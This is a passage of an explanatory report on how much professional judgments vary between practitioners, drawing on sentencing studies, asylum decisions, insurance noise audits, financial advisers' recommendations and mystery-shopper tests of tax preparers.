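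| Outside pathology reports at a cancer centre | about 2,700 | 6.2% |
| Cancer patients with a second opinion | 120 | 11% |
| Internal medicine patients in Utrecht | 173 | 13% |
| General medicine patients referred to Mayo Clinic | 286 | 21% |
| Patients with back or neck complaints | 485 | 47% |

The highest rate is more than a hundred times the lowest, so averaging the rates or treating the middle of the table as typical would be misleading. Doctors in the lower rows saw patients whose conditions were more uncertain, and the second doctor often had information that the first had lacked, so the higher rates don't mean these doctors were a hundred times less careful.

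Two competent pathologists nearly always agree on a slide when the case is clear, and a second review of unselected cases changes the diagnosis in an important way in roughly one case in 80 to 280. On borderline slides, agreement can fall to about half, and for atypia, pathologists agree with their own earlier readings hardly more often. A pathology service can have a low overall rate of changed diagnoses even if its pathologists agree only about half the time in one category, so a patient with a borderline result can learn very little from the overall rate.

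The figures are a much weaker guide to error. The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology* (2015), a presentation on its guideline for case review, drew on a literature in which reviewers always find disagreements but few researchers followed the patients to learn the outcome. Doctors can also disagree without either being wrong if the boundary between their answers is arbitrary, as it may be for atypia.

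The figures also don't establish what level of agreement patients should accept. Trained clinicians using draft criteria in ordinary interviews reached a kappa of 0.28 for depression, and the fact that this level is usual doesn't make it good enough.

The largest gap in this research is everyday advice. Most studies use slides and scans because they are easy to send to a hundred readers, and to send again nine months later. Far less is known about how often a family doctor would give the same patient the same recommendation about a sore back, a blood-pressure tablet or a child's fever on two different days. This is hard to test because the patient can't be presented as new a second time, and the doctor may remember the first visit. The evidence from Utrecht and lung cancer suggests that treatment recommendations vary more than the diagnoses behind them, but those patients had all sought a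 second opinion.

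## How much does a legal outcome depend on which judge or lawyer handles the case?

Judges decide cases rather than advise on them, but court data can avoid the selection problem that affects second-opinion figures for doctors. Many courthouses assign new cases to judges at random, so judges in the same courthouse receive a similar mix. Most of the research covers criminal sentences in the US federal courts, where judges must set a numerical sentence in each case.

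### Fifty judges, the same files

In the spring of 1974 the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont, which together form the Second Circuit, carried out what would now be called a noise audit of themselves. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, describe the exercise. Fifty judges each received about 30 presentence reports, the files in which a probation officer sets out a convicted defendant's crime, record and background. The first 20 files came from real cases, with names and dates altered, and the organisers chose them to represent the courts' ordinary work. Each judge wrote down the sentence he or she would impose. Five of the 20 cases show the spread (fines omitted):

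| Defendant's offence | Most severe sentence | Median sentence | Least severe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years in prison | 10 years | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years in prison | 10 years | 5 years |
| Income tax offence | 3 years in prison | 1 year | 3 months |
| Possession of narcotics | 2 years in prison | 1 year | 1 year's probation |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years in prison | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

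In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. The disagreement remained in 12 cases even when Partridge and Eldridge excluded the five most severe and five least severe sentences in each case, so a few unusually harsh or lenient judges don't explain it. Parole would have reduced some of the differences in sentence length. In the extortion case, for example, the earliest possible release ranged from one year to six years and eight months. But parole could not resolve disagreements about whether to imprison a defendant in the first place.

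Almost all the judges were severe in some cases and lenient in others, relative to their colleagues. Only a few were consistently harsh or lenient, which is the pattern level noise would produce. Experienced judges disagreed as much as newer ones, and judges in the same district disagreed nearly as much as judges in different ones. Partridge and Eldridge also used the last ten files to look for particular facts that divided the judges. For example, half the judges might read that a defendant had pleaded guilty, and the other half that a jury had convicted him. The judges disagreed about how to treat some of these facts, but settling those disagreements would not have noticeably narrowed the range of sentences.

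A later study by Brian Forst and Charles Wellford measured both kinds of noise by asking 264 federal judges to sentence a different set of hypothetical defendants. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Presentencing, Inter-Judge, and Regional Disparity*, a 2004 review of the research, differences in judges' overall severity accounted for 21% of the variance in sentences, and their disagreements about particular kinds of case accounted for another 34%. However, some of this apparent pattern noise may be occasion noise. The judges in the 1974 exercise sentenced each defendant only once, and its definition of disparity deliberately excluded changes in a single judge's mood.

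The judges might have disagreed less over real defendants. They never met the people in the files, and they may have taken less care because nobody would go to prison as a result. Partridge and Eldridge thought the possible lack of care was the more serious problem, because meeting a defendant would probably shift most judges in the same direction. To check this, they looked at judges with at least five years' experience sentencing familiar types of crime, who should have needed the least deliberation. Those judges' sentences varied about as much. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the exercise was a reasonable guide to the courtroom, but only real sentences could settle the point.

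### What random assignment can show

In real cases, each defendant has only one judge, so if Judge Reyes gives longer sentences than Judge Stone, she may simply have had more serious cases. Random assignment removes that explanation, because over several hundred cases both judges should receive about the same share of first offenders, large frauds and armed robberies. Researchers don't have to measure these differences to rule them out.

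Chance will still produce small differences, but their likely size can be calculated. Suppose that sentences in a courthouse have a standard deviation of 50 months and that two judges each sentence 200 people. The difference between their averages has a standard error of 5 months, so if only chance were at work, the averages would be within about 10 months of each other 95% of the time. A gap of 15 months would almost certainly come from a difference between the judges.

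The method works only for comparisons within one courthouse. Courts in Atlanta and New York hear different cases, so a difference in sentences between the cities could reflect different crimes. In *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999) therefore compared each judge only with others in the same city. They also left out senior judges, who may choose their cases, and any courthouse where they could not confirm that assignment was random.

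The larger weakness is that averages hide pattern noise. Suppose Judge Reyes gives two years for fraud and six for drug dealing, while Judge Stone does the reverse. If each sentences equal numbers of both, they both average four years, yet every defendant's sentence differs by four years depending on the judge. Hofer and colleagues call the difference in averages the "tip of the iceberg". Researchers can recover part of the hidden variation by comparing judges separately for each type of crime, but two judges who disagree about which frauds are serious can still have the same average for fraud.

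In asylum cases the same weakness has led to a dispute about whether judges disagree at all. *Refugee Roulette*, an influential 2007 article, compared how often American immigration judges granted asylum. Among 23 judges in Los Angeles who had each heard at least 50 Chinese applicants, the rate ran from 9% to 81%. The authors concluded that the clerk's random choice was often the most important moment in a case. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, object that such rates cannot show how often two judges would agree. Two judges who each grant half their cases might agree on every applicant, or on none. (The argument works in both directions, since equal rates are no evidence of agreement either. Very unequal rates do imply a good deal of disagreement. If two judges would grant 9% and 81% of the same cases, they must differ on at least 72%.)

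Auerbach and Sobel reanalysed asylum applications filed between 2007 and 2014 in the 16 busiest courts. They paired the judge in each case with a colleague hearing cases on the same day, and estimated the chance that each would grant asylum. From these data, they could only place average agreement between 63% and 88%. Their preferred figure is 78%, which assumes that evidence missing from the records, such as how persuasive the applicant's story was, increases agreement between judges as much as the recorded facts do. They conclude that earlier condemnations of the courts are largely unsubstantiated.

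Their correction of the method is sound, and the extremes that *Refugee Roulette* reported were not typical pairs of judges. But 78% agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because more than one applicant in five would have had a different result before the second judge. Two judges who ignored the facts and granted asylum at their court's usual rate would have agreed 67.5% of the time. The kappa formula gives only about 0.33 for these averages, although Auerbach and Sobel reject kappa for this purpose because judges who see the same evidence would never decide independently. In West Los Angeles, where only 9% of applications succeeded, agreement above 80% is almost guaranteed, as it was for the dogs that nearly all passed their eye examinations. "Not granted" also covers withdrawn, abandoned and otherwise closed cases, and judges formally denied only about 10% of the applications.

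New York is a better test because it has a third of the cases and a success rate of 56%. Six of the 20 busiest judges there differed from their colleagues by more than 30 percentage points in the average case. If the missing evidence made no difference, two New York judges would agree about 60% of the time.

### Sentencing under binding guidelines

Congress had the 1974 exercise in mind when it passed the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which created the Sentencing Commission to write rules for federal judges. Until then a judge could choose any sentence within broad legal limits and did not have to explain it. Under the commission's guidelines, which applied to crimes committed from November 1987, the judge adds and subtracts points for facts such as the amount of money stolen, the quantity of drugs and the defendant's past convictions. The totals determine which of 258 cells in a table applies,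 and each cell gives a range of months. The top of the range can exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater. A judge who went outside the range had to give reasons, and either side could appeal.

Hofer and colleagues treated the change as a natural experiment and compared sentences from 1984–85 with sentences from 1994–95. Their cleanest comparison used 42 judges in nine cities who sentenced in both periods, so new appointments could not explain the result. Differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 2.32% of the variance in sentences before the guidelines and 1.24% under them. In a wider comparison of 41 cities, with whichever judges were serving at the time, the figure fell from 2.40% to 1.64%.

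Before the guidelines, the judge accounted for 2.32% of the variance in sentences, which meant that a typical defendant's sentence was about 7.9 months longer or shorter because of the judge. The percentage is small because variance is made of squared differences, and most of it comes from the gap between minor and serious crimes. The guidelines reduced the percentage, but federal sentences became much longer over the decade, so the judge's effect was still 7.6 months. In the 41 cities, it rose from 8.9 months to 9.7.

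James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith found a clearer improvement, also using random assignment. They estimated that sentences from two typical judges in the same city would differ by an average of 4.9 months in 1986–87, or 17% of the average sentence. In 1988–93 the difference was 3.9 months, or 11%. The U.S. Sentencing Commission drew on both studies when it concluded that its guidelines had significantly reduced differences between judges. The Commission was assessing its own work, and two of the first study's three authors were on its staff, but Anderson and his colleagues were outsiders.

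The evidence on pattern noise is mixed. Hofer and colleagues measured how much judges disagreed about seven broad types of crime. The share of variance due to this disagreement rose from 5.2% to 6.9% among the 42 judges who served throughout, but fell from 6.0% to 4.8% in the larger group. In both periods and both groups, it was at least twice the share due to judges' overall severity. The share due to overall severity fell from 7.5% to 4.6% in drug cases but rose in robbery and immigration cases.

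These real sentences also suggest that the paper exercises overstated the problem. The economist Joel Waldfogel analysed cases from one California district before the guidelines and attributed 2.3% of the variance to judges' overall severity (level noise) and 9% to their disagreements about types of case (pattern noise). The corresponding figures from Forst and Wellford's paper exercise were 21% and 34%. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because they depend on how much the cases themselves differ. But pattern noise was larger than level noise in both studies, and about four times as large in the real cases.

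The guidelines deserve less credit than the drop in sentencing disparity suggests. Before 1987 the parole authorities had guidelines of their own and often evened out the time prisoners served, though they did so after sentencing and less visibly. When the Commission compared eight closely matched groups of offenders, the sentences judges announced varied less under the new system in all eight, but the time offenders could expect to spend in prison varied significantly less in only three.

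### After *Booker*

In 2005 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that binding sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and it made them advisory. After two 2007 decisions, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, appeal courts had to defer to sentences outside the guideline range, and judges could depart from the guidelines simply because they disagreed with the policy behind them. Researchers could then study what happened when judges regained discretion.

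Ryan Scott looked first at ten judges in Boston. According to the summary of his results in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013), the judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled. In cases with no mandatory minimum, the average sentences of the lenient and severe judges came to differ by more than two years. Some judges still sentenced below the recommended range in roughly 16% of cases, about as often as before, while others did so in as many as 53%.

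Ten judges in one courthouse may not be typical. Yang's draft linked more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009 to their judges and again relied on random assignment. Being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. The published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014), used a smaller set of almost 400,000 defendants and also reported that disparities had doubled.

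The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) then compared judges' sentencing with the average for their own city, in 30 major cities over three periods after *Booker*. The standard deviation among judges rose in 23 of the 27 cities that had enough judges to calculate one. The average standard deviation rose from 5.8 in the first period to 7.7 in the second and 8.3 in the third, with the increase slowing after 2011.

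| Comparison | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 42 judges, 1984–85 and 1994–95 | Typical effect of the judge | 7.9 months (2.32% of variance) | 7.6 months (1.24%) |
| All judges in 41 cities, same years | Typical effect of the judge | 8.9 months (2.40% of variance) | 9.7 months (1.64%) |
| Judges serving in both eras, 1986–87 and 1988–93 | Expected gap between two judges | 4.9 months (17% of average sentence) | 3.9 months (11%) |
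| National data, before *Booker* and after *Gall* | Effect of a judge one standard deviation harsher | 2.6 months | 5.3 months |
| 27 cities, first and last periods after *Booker* | Standard deviation among judges, on the Commission's scale | 5.8 | 8.3 |

The rows use different measures, so only the change within each row is informative. For example, the 2.6 months before *Booker* does not mean that judges' sentences had become much more similar since 1995.

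Not everyone accepts that *Booker* caused disparities between judges, or that the disparities are real. Yang criticised the Commission's 2012 report for ignoring differences in judges' caseloads and for including districts that may not assign cases at random. The 2019 figures begin only after the decision, so they can't show what it changed. They are consistent with a slow effect, though, since Yang found that judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than colleagues who had once been bound by them. TRAC, a records-research group at Syracuse University, addressed the caseload problem in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* by publishing each judge's mix of cases beside his or her sentences. Yang notes that this study, which covered 2007 to 2011, found unexplained differences in over half of the courthouses it examined.

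Amy Baron-Evans and Kate Stith defended *Booker* on different grounds, writing that it had improved the "quality, transparency, and rationality" of federal sentencing. Stith held this view even though she had found that the guidelines narrowed differences. In a 2010 survey of federal judges, 75% said that advisory guidelines served the purposes of sentencing best, and 3% preferred the binding ones. This argument is about whether sentences are right rather than uniform, so differences in their length cannot refute it. The evidence is fairly strong that judges in the same courthouse differed more in the years after *Booker* than in the years just before it. It is less certain how much of the increase the judges themselves caused, because prosecutors' choices may also have contributed.

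### Prosecutors, and cases that only look alike

Sentencing guidelines bind the judge, but a prosecutor decides what to charge, which facts to put in a plea agreement and whether to ask for an extra penalty. Critics argue that the guidelines moved discretion from judges to prosecutors without removing it. In a 1996 survey that the U.S. Sentencing Commission cites, about three-quarters of federal trial judges said that prosecutors had more influence on the final sentence than judges did.

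Sentencing records partly support the idea that outcomes depend on the prosecutor. Federal law doubles the minimum sentence for a drug trafficker with an earlier drug felony, but only if the prosecutor files a notice. Past convictions are easy to prove, so weak evidence rarely explains a decision not to file. Yet in samples from 1995 and 2000, fewer than 7% of eligible offenders received the increase. In the 2000 sample, about 20% of drug and violent offenders who had used a gun received the separate statutory penalty for it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission could not tell whether prosecutors had good reasons for choosing these offenders, and it noted that Black offenders made up a larger share of those who received the gun penalty than of those who qualified for it.

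The outcome also depends on where the prosecutor works. John Gleeson, a federal judge and former prosecutor, described two similar drug couriers who arrive in different districts, only one of which has an agreed programme of reductions for couriers. The courier in the other district could face a penalty more than 50% higher.

Some of the apparent difference between judges may come from how prosecutors respond to them. Yang found that prosecutors seemed to apply mandatory minimums selectively, depending on which judge had the case. Random assignment gives judges similar defendants, but prosecutors may charge those defendants differently once they know who the judge is. Yang warned that restricting judges' discretion again might leave a substantial source of the disparity unaddressed.

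A second objection is that rules can make sentences uniform by ignoring differences that matter. Drug quantity weighs heavily in the guidelines, and mandatory minimums often depend on it alone. Someone caught with slightly more than the threshold amount may get little or no reduction for having played a minor part. In 2002, mandatory minimums raised the sentences of more than 6,000 people, a tenth of all federal offenders, above the range the guidelines would otherwise have given. Under measures of disparity, two identical sentences count as a success even if the offenders were not alike.

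Rules can also replace noise with bias. Federal law at the time treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder, and the guidelines adopted that ratio. Hofer and colleagues report that the gap between the average sentences of Black and white offenders widened under the guidelines, and they cite research that traced the increase largely to drug trafficking cases, particularly those involving crack. The Commission later decided that the ratio was not sufficiently justified, but Congress rejected its proposal to equalise the penalties. If the Commission was right, judges who followed the rule all made the same error. This kind of error is much harder to measure than disagreement between judges, because no outcome or expert panel can establish the proper length of a sentence.

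### What a lawyer can tell a client

A defendant's sentence depends in part on which prosecutor handles the case. The sentencing studies do not cover lawyers who advise clients, however. None gave the same file to a group of defence lawyers and asked each whether the client should accept a plea offer, or asked a group of civil lawyers what the same claim was worth. The disagreement rates for judges are therefore not estimates of how much legal advice varies.

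Differences between judges limit how accurate a lawyer's advice can be. If the lawyer for the defendant in the 1974 extortion case had to predict the sentence before anyone knew who the judge would be, the best single forecast would be the median, ten years. But a quarter of the judges would have given the defendant 15 years or more, and another quarter eight years or less. A lawyer who predicts ten years will therefore often be badly wrong without having made a mistake, and if one lawyer predicts eight years and another predicts 15, each prediction may match the sentence a real judge would give.

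Knowing which judge will hear a case helps a lawyer predict the sentence less than one might expect. Most of the variation between judges is pattern noise, meaning that they differ in which kinds of cases they treat more harshly, and less of it comes from overall severity. The lawyer therefore can't simply add a few years for a harsh judge or subtract a few for a lenient one, and needs to know how this judge has treated similar defendants, of whom there may be few. It is sounder to give the extortion defendant a range of sentences, with the chance of a sentence near each end.

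## How much does financial, insurance and tax advice depend on who gives it?

An insurance company ran a test on its own staff that was much like giving one client's file to a group of lawyers, which the sentencing studies never did. The exercise first drew Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors to the subject of noise. Popular accounts still quote its results, but different accounts sometimes quote different results.

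### An insurance company tests its own staff

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe the audit in *Noise* without naming the company. Underwriters and claims adjusters took part. Underwriters quote premiums for financial risks, such as a bank's possible losses from fraud or rogue trading. Adjusters estimate the eventual cost of claims, such as one for a worker who has permanently lost the use of his right hand, and then negotiate with the claimant's representative. Each request normally goes to whoever is free, so a customer gets one person's figure and never learns what a colleague would have said.

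Executives wrote five detailed, representative cases for each group. Each employee judged two or three of them, working alone and unaware that the exercise was about differences between colleagues. Noise was defined as the gap between two people's figures for the same case, divided by the average of the two. Quotes of $9,500 and $10,500 are $1,000 apart and average $10,000, so they differ by 10%. Most of the company's executives expected a difference of 10% or less. In a later survey of 828 chief executives and senior managers in various industries, the median guess for similar experts was also 10%.

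The median difference between two underwriters' quotes was 55% of the average of the two. Quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by that much ($7,200 ÷ $13,100), and the higher is 76% above the lower. For claims adjusters, the median difference was 43%.

Customers who are quoted too much may go to a competitor, while those quoted too little are likely to sign, so the company loses good business and keeps underpriced contracts. One senior executive estimated the annual cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars. The company's data are not public, so outsiders cannot check this estimate or recalculate the percentages.

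The published figures differ, so a check would be useful. *Noise* reports a median difference of 55% between underwriters and 43% between adjusters, and strategy+business' review of the book, *How noisy is your company?* (2021), repeats both figures. But in a 2018 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman gave 50% for underwriters and about 58% for adjusters, which would make adjusters the noisier group rather than the steadier one. An interview in Contagious also puts the average difference between underwriters at about 50%. The book's use of medians doesn't explain its higher figure for underwriters, since a few very wide gaps would normally pull an average above the median. The book is the safer source because it describes the design and the measure in most detail, but its figure for adjusters is less certain than its figure for underwriters.

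Kahneman told Cowen that the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time" in assessing risk, but the audit can't show that. If one bank's risk merits a premium of $10,000 and another's merits $200,000, two underwriters whose quotes typically differ by 76% will still nearly always charge the second bank far more. How useful their judgment is depends on how much the cases differ. The intraclass correlation accounts for this variation, but the insurance company's measure doesn't.

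The percentages also mix different kinds of noise. strategy+business cites the underwriters' differences as an example of pattern noise, but the published medians don't separate pattern noise from level or occasion noise, so the company can't tell from them which remedy to choose.

Managers at an asset management firm heard about the results and ran a smaller audit. They asked 42 experienced investors at the firm to estimate the fair value of one stock from a one-page description of the business, with simplified accounts for the past three years and projections for the next two. Sibony and Sunstein give the median difference as 41%. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly it was 44%, but he was describing an average, so the two figures may well be compatible.

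| Who judged | What they estimated | Median difference in *Noise* | Higher figure ÷ lower figure | Figure given elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | Premium for a financial risk | 55% | 1.76 | 50% (Kahneman, 2018) |
| Claims adjusters | Cost of a claim | 43% | 1.55 | 58% (Kahneman, 2018) |
| Investors at one firm | Fair value of one stock | 41% | 1.52 | 44% on average (Sibony) |

Rival traders are bound to disagree about the value of a stock, and *Noise* excludes such disagreement from its definition of noise. These 42 people, however, worked for the same firm and used the same valuation methods. The exercise covered only one stock, which is a weakness because some companies are much harder to value than others.

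### Advice to investors

*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014), a working paper published in final form in 2017, is the largest study of the advice people get on how much of their savings to put into stocks. Four large Canadian financial institutions supplied records on more than 10,000 advisers and their 800,000 clients. The records included each client's age, income, occupation, risk tolerance, investment horizon and financial knowledge, which ought to determine how much risk the client takes.

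Together, these characteristics explained only 13% of the variation in clients' *risky share*, the proportion of a portfolio held in equities. When Foerster and colleagues added the adviser's identity, the figure rose to 32%, so the adviser explained about one and a half times as much as all the client characteristics combined. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the risky share by 20 percentage points, whereas the share fell by 5 to 10 points as clients approached retirement. The adviser mattered even more to how much of the equity money stayed in Canadian funds, where client characteristics explained 4% of the variation and advisers nearly 28%.

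Advisers adjusted portfolios to their clients' risk tolerance. The least risk-tolerant clients held 40% of their portfolios in risky assets on average, and the most risk-tolerant held 80%. But some adjustments were the opposite of what portfolio theory recommends. Self-employed people and people who worked in finance held slightly more in equities than other clients, although their incomes were more likely to fall when the stock market did.

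Unlike judges' cases, which are assigned at random, clients choose their advisers. If cautious people seek out cautious advisers, an adviser's clients will resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the advice. To separate the client's influence from the adviser's, Foerster and colleagues looked at clients who had changed advisers. Among these clients, the client's identity alone explained 30% of the variation in risky share, and adding the adviser's identity raised that to 45%.

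The adviser's influence survives this test, but the comparison with the client looks different. Among clients who switched, the client's identity explained 30% and the adviser's added 15 points. The claim that the adviser matters more than the client is therefore true of the characteristics on file, and not of everything that makes one client different from another. (Some of the 30% may be inertia, if people bring their old investments along to a new adviser.)

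The Canadian study measured something close to level noise, because an adviser's effect is an average over all of their clients. Among judges, pattern noise was larger than level noise. We can't tell from the study's records whether this is also true of advisers, because the records show what clients held but not what their advisers recommended. The unexplained variation includes pattern noise, but also the effects of unrecorded circumstances and of decisions clients made against advice.

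More than half of the advisers kept investments at their firm, and their personal risk-taking was by far the strongest predictor of their clients' risk-taking, even after allowing for the characteristics of both advisers and clients. Foerster and colleagues suggest that advisers project their own preferences and beliefs onto their clients.

### Too little tailoring and too much variation

The same advisers can treat their clients too much alike and also differ too much from one another. Suppose, for example, that sound advice would put 30% of a retired widow's savings into equities and 80% of a young engineer's, and that both consult the same three advisers.

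| | Widow | Engineer | Adviser's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Lund | 45% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Ms Marsh | 60% | 65% | 62.5% |
| Mr Novak | 75% | 80% | 77.5% |
| Average for the client | 60% | 65% | 62.5% |
| Sound advice | 30% | 80% | 55% |

Each adviser's recommendations for the two clients differ by 5 points, when they should differ by 50. For either client, Mr Lund's and Mr Novak's recommendations differ by 30 points. The client accounts for 4% of the variation in these six recommendations, with a variance of 6.25 against 150 for the adviser. The recommendations vary too little between clients and too much between advisers because each adviser starts from a personal favourite figure and hardly adjusts it.

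Making the advisers agree would fix only one of the faults. If Mr Lund and Mr Novak adopted Ms Marsh's figures, the noise would disappear, but the widow would still hold twice as much in equities as she should.

But more tailoring can add noise. If Mr Lund began to adjust for a client's mortgage and Mr Novak for her health, their averages might move closer together while their advice to particular clients moved further apart, turning level noise into pattern noise. A *lifecycle fund* avoids this problem by setting the proportion of equities only by the investor's age. Foerster and colleagues calculated that advised clients paid more each year than they would have paid for such a fund, by about 1.7% of their assets. Advisers may justify some of that cost in other ways, such as by helping people save or planning for taxes, but the Canadian portfolios show little sign that clients were paying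 for investments tailored to them.

An experiment in Germany avoided the problem of clients choosing their advisers by assigning profiles of fictional investors to participants at random. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) asked 424 independent financial advisers and 450 members of the public to recommend how much each of five fictional investors should put into risky assets for retirement. The members of the public had all passed a short financial literacy test. Each profile listed 14 characteristics. Participants had nothing to sell, so commissions could not influence their answers.

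Both groups adjusted their recommendations to the investor, mostly as economic theory would suggest. They recommended less risk for older people, novices and the risk-averse, and more for people with higher incomes and less debt. The professionals responded more strongly than the public to the investor's age and risk tolerance. But participants who took more risk in their own portfolios also recommended more risk to others. Rumpf and colleagues thus reproduced the Canadian pattern even though advisers and clients weren't matched, which makes the pattern much harder to dismiss. The professionals' recommendations also depended more than the public's on their own risk tolerance, and even on their own income.

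The advisers also disagreed about which facts mattered. Rumpf and colleagues asked them to tick the characteristics they considered applicable, and 82% of the professionals ticked at least one. Of those, about nine in ten ticked age, but only a little over half ticked self-employment or the debt on the investor's property, and fewer than half ticked marriage. These differences are a likely source of pattern noise.

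The experiment isn't strictly a noise audit, because participants saw different sets of profiles. Rumpf and colleagues had to use a statistical model to estimate how far two advisers would differ about the same person, and five answers per adviser is little data for that. The professionals were also volunteers. The researchers wrote to 10,000 advisers, and about 4% completed the survey, perhaps those most interested in how their advice compared with their colleagues', since that comparison was the reward for taking part.

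Real meetings involve pressures that an online survey leaves out. In a 2012 study, Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent undercover shoppers to first meetings with financial advisers. According to Rumpf and colleagues' summary, the advisers went along with costly mistakes, such as chasing whatever had recently done well, and steered even shoppers who held cheap index-type portfolios towards expensive, actively managed funds.

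Both findings are closer to bias than to noise. Pushing expensive funds is an error that advisers share, so a second opinion would do little to reveal it. Because advisers also go along with clients' mistakes, two people with identical finances could get different advice from the same adviser if they held different opinions. Commissions are probably only part of the reason advisers recommend expensive funds. Rumpf and colleagues cite later research by Juhani Linnainmaa and others in which advisers made the same mistakes with their own money, even after leaving the industry. Many of them apparently believed in what they were recommending.

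### Tax returns, where there is a right answer

Undercover visits to tax preparers can test correctness as well as consistency, because the facts of a case determine the right refund, whereas nobody can say exactly what the right portfolio would have been for most investors.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, carried out the best-known undercover visits. For *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014), GAO investigators posed as taxpayers and visited 19 randomly selected preparers in one metropolitan area. Only two calculated the correct refund. The errors ranged from a refund $52 too small to one $3,718 too large.

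The preparers were inconsistent, but their errors also leaned heavily in one direction. In 12 of the 19 visits, the preparer left out income that doesn't appear on an employer's wage statement, such as cash tips. This omission always lowers taxable income, so if most preparers make it, they share a bias towards large refunds. A client who compared two preparers might find two refunds that were both too big, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, can demand the excess back.

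Nineteen visits are too few for a reliable error rate. Even if they were a random sample of the whole industry, 2 correct returns out of 19 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 33%. GAO warned that its results could not be generalised, but it found support for them in IRS audits of tax returns from 2006 to 2009. Based on those audits, an estimated 60% of returns from paid preparers contained errors, compared with 50% of returns people prepared themselves. But people with complicated finances are more likely to pay for help, so the gap doesn't prove that preparers do worse than their clients would have.

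GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2006) describes an earlier set of 19 visits to outlets of several tax preparation chains. Five preparers obtained extra refunds of up to almost $2,000 that the taxpayer wasn't owed, while two made mistakes that cost the taxpayer more than $1,500. Ten of the 19 failed to report business income. In the nine visits where the taxpayer could have itemised deductions, seven preparers either didn't itemise or missed some of the available deductions. Leaving out income raises the refund and missing deductions lowers it, so a preparer who does both could come close to the right total by accident.

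The Center for Taxpayer Rights, a non-profit organisation that wants Congress to regulate preparers, arranged a larger test in the 2025 filing season. Its testers made 53 visits in six states to preparers without professional credentials. Leddy, in *New Report Fuels Calls to Regulate Uncredentialed Tax Preparers*, reports that they came away with 25 completed returns. Accounting Today's *Mystery shoppers find widespread problems at tax preparers* describes the three stories they told:

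| Tester's story | Returns prepared | Incorrect returns |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarried parents living with their two children | 11 | 9 |
| Two adults and one young child | 6 | 6 |
| Employee who also runs a business from home | 8 | 8 |

(The six in the middle row are what remains of the 25 after the other two.)

Every return in the second and third stories was wrong, but the preparers made the same error in one and different errors in the other. In the second, every preparer classified the child as a "qualifying child" instead of a "qualifying relative", and claimed the wrong credits as a result. A noise audit would have missed this error because all the preparers made it. In the third, which involved a home business, some preparers left out cash income, some invented deductions and some misapplied the rules for a home office. The Center's report, as quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *Uncredentialed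 tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions, review shows*, describes "wildly different results on the returns". A client in this case could have discovered that something was wrong by visiting a second preparer.

Two preparers got the unmarried parents' return right and nine got it wrong. Of the 55 possible pairs of these returns, 18 (2 × 9) have one right and one wrong. Two preparers picked at random would therefore have disagreed about a third of the time, and more often if the nine made different mistakes.

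The 25 returns probably make the preparers the testers visited look worse than they were. When a tester left without a return, the preparer had typically refused to go ahead because the tester had no Social Security card for a child they wanted to claim. Refusing may well have been right, and if so, the error rates leave out the more careful preparers. The refusals are also a form of inconsistency, though a less harmful one, since a family with the same papers could get a finished return at one office and nothing at the next. The Center didn't test accountants or other credentialed preparers, so its figures can't be used to compare them with the preparers it did test.

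A lack of credentials can't be the whole explanation, however, because the tax agency's own staff, who don't earn commissions or compete for customers, make similar mistakes. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration sent inspectors to the walk-in centres where the IRS answers taxpayers' questions. Cohn (2026), in *IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers provided wrong answers*, reports that staff gave incorrect tax law advice in nearly half of the visits. For example, inspectors got a wrong answer four times when they asked whether a taxpayer could claim a credit for a dependant's college tuition, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*.

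If half the staff get a yes-or-no question wrong, asking at a second centre is little help to a taxpayer. The two answers will conflict half the time, and when they match, they are as likely to be wrong as right.

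## What do professions do about advisors who disagree?

Professions seldom set a figure for how often their members must agree, and mostly rely on four other methods. Courts tolerate any answer that competent colleagues would defend, and financial regulators require advisers to have reasons and record them. Screening programmes have a second person read the same scan, and laboratories must pass tests on samples with known answers. The laboratory tests have numerical pass marks, but for correct answers rather than agreement. The main exception is the federal sentencing guidelines, which limited how far apart two judges' sentences could be until *Booker* made them advisory.

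### Disagreement that the law protects

The leading English test of professional negligence comes from a trial at which the experts disagreed. John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, a psychiatric treatment that induces a seizure, and sued the hospital. MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men*, an account by a doctors' defence organisation, describes the February 1957 hearing. One distinguished psychiatrist called the decision not to restrain Bolam "foolhardy" and said he always warned patients of the hazards. Several others thought Bolam's doctor had acted properly, and the jury found for the hospital.

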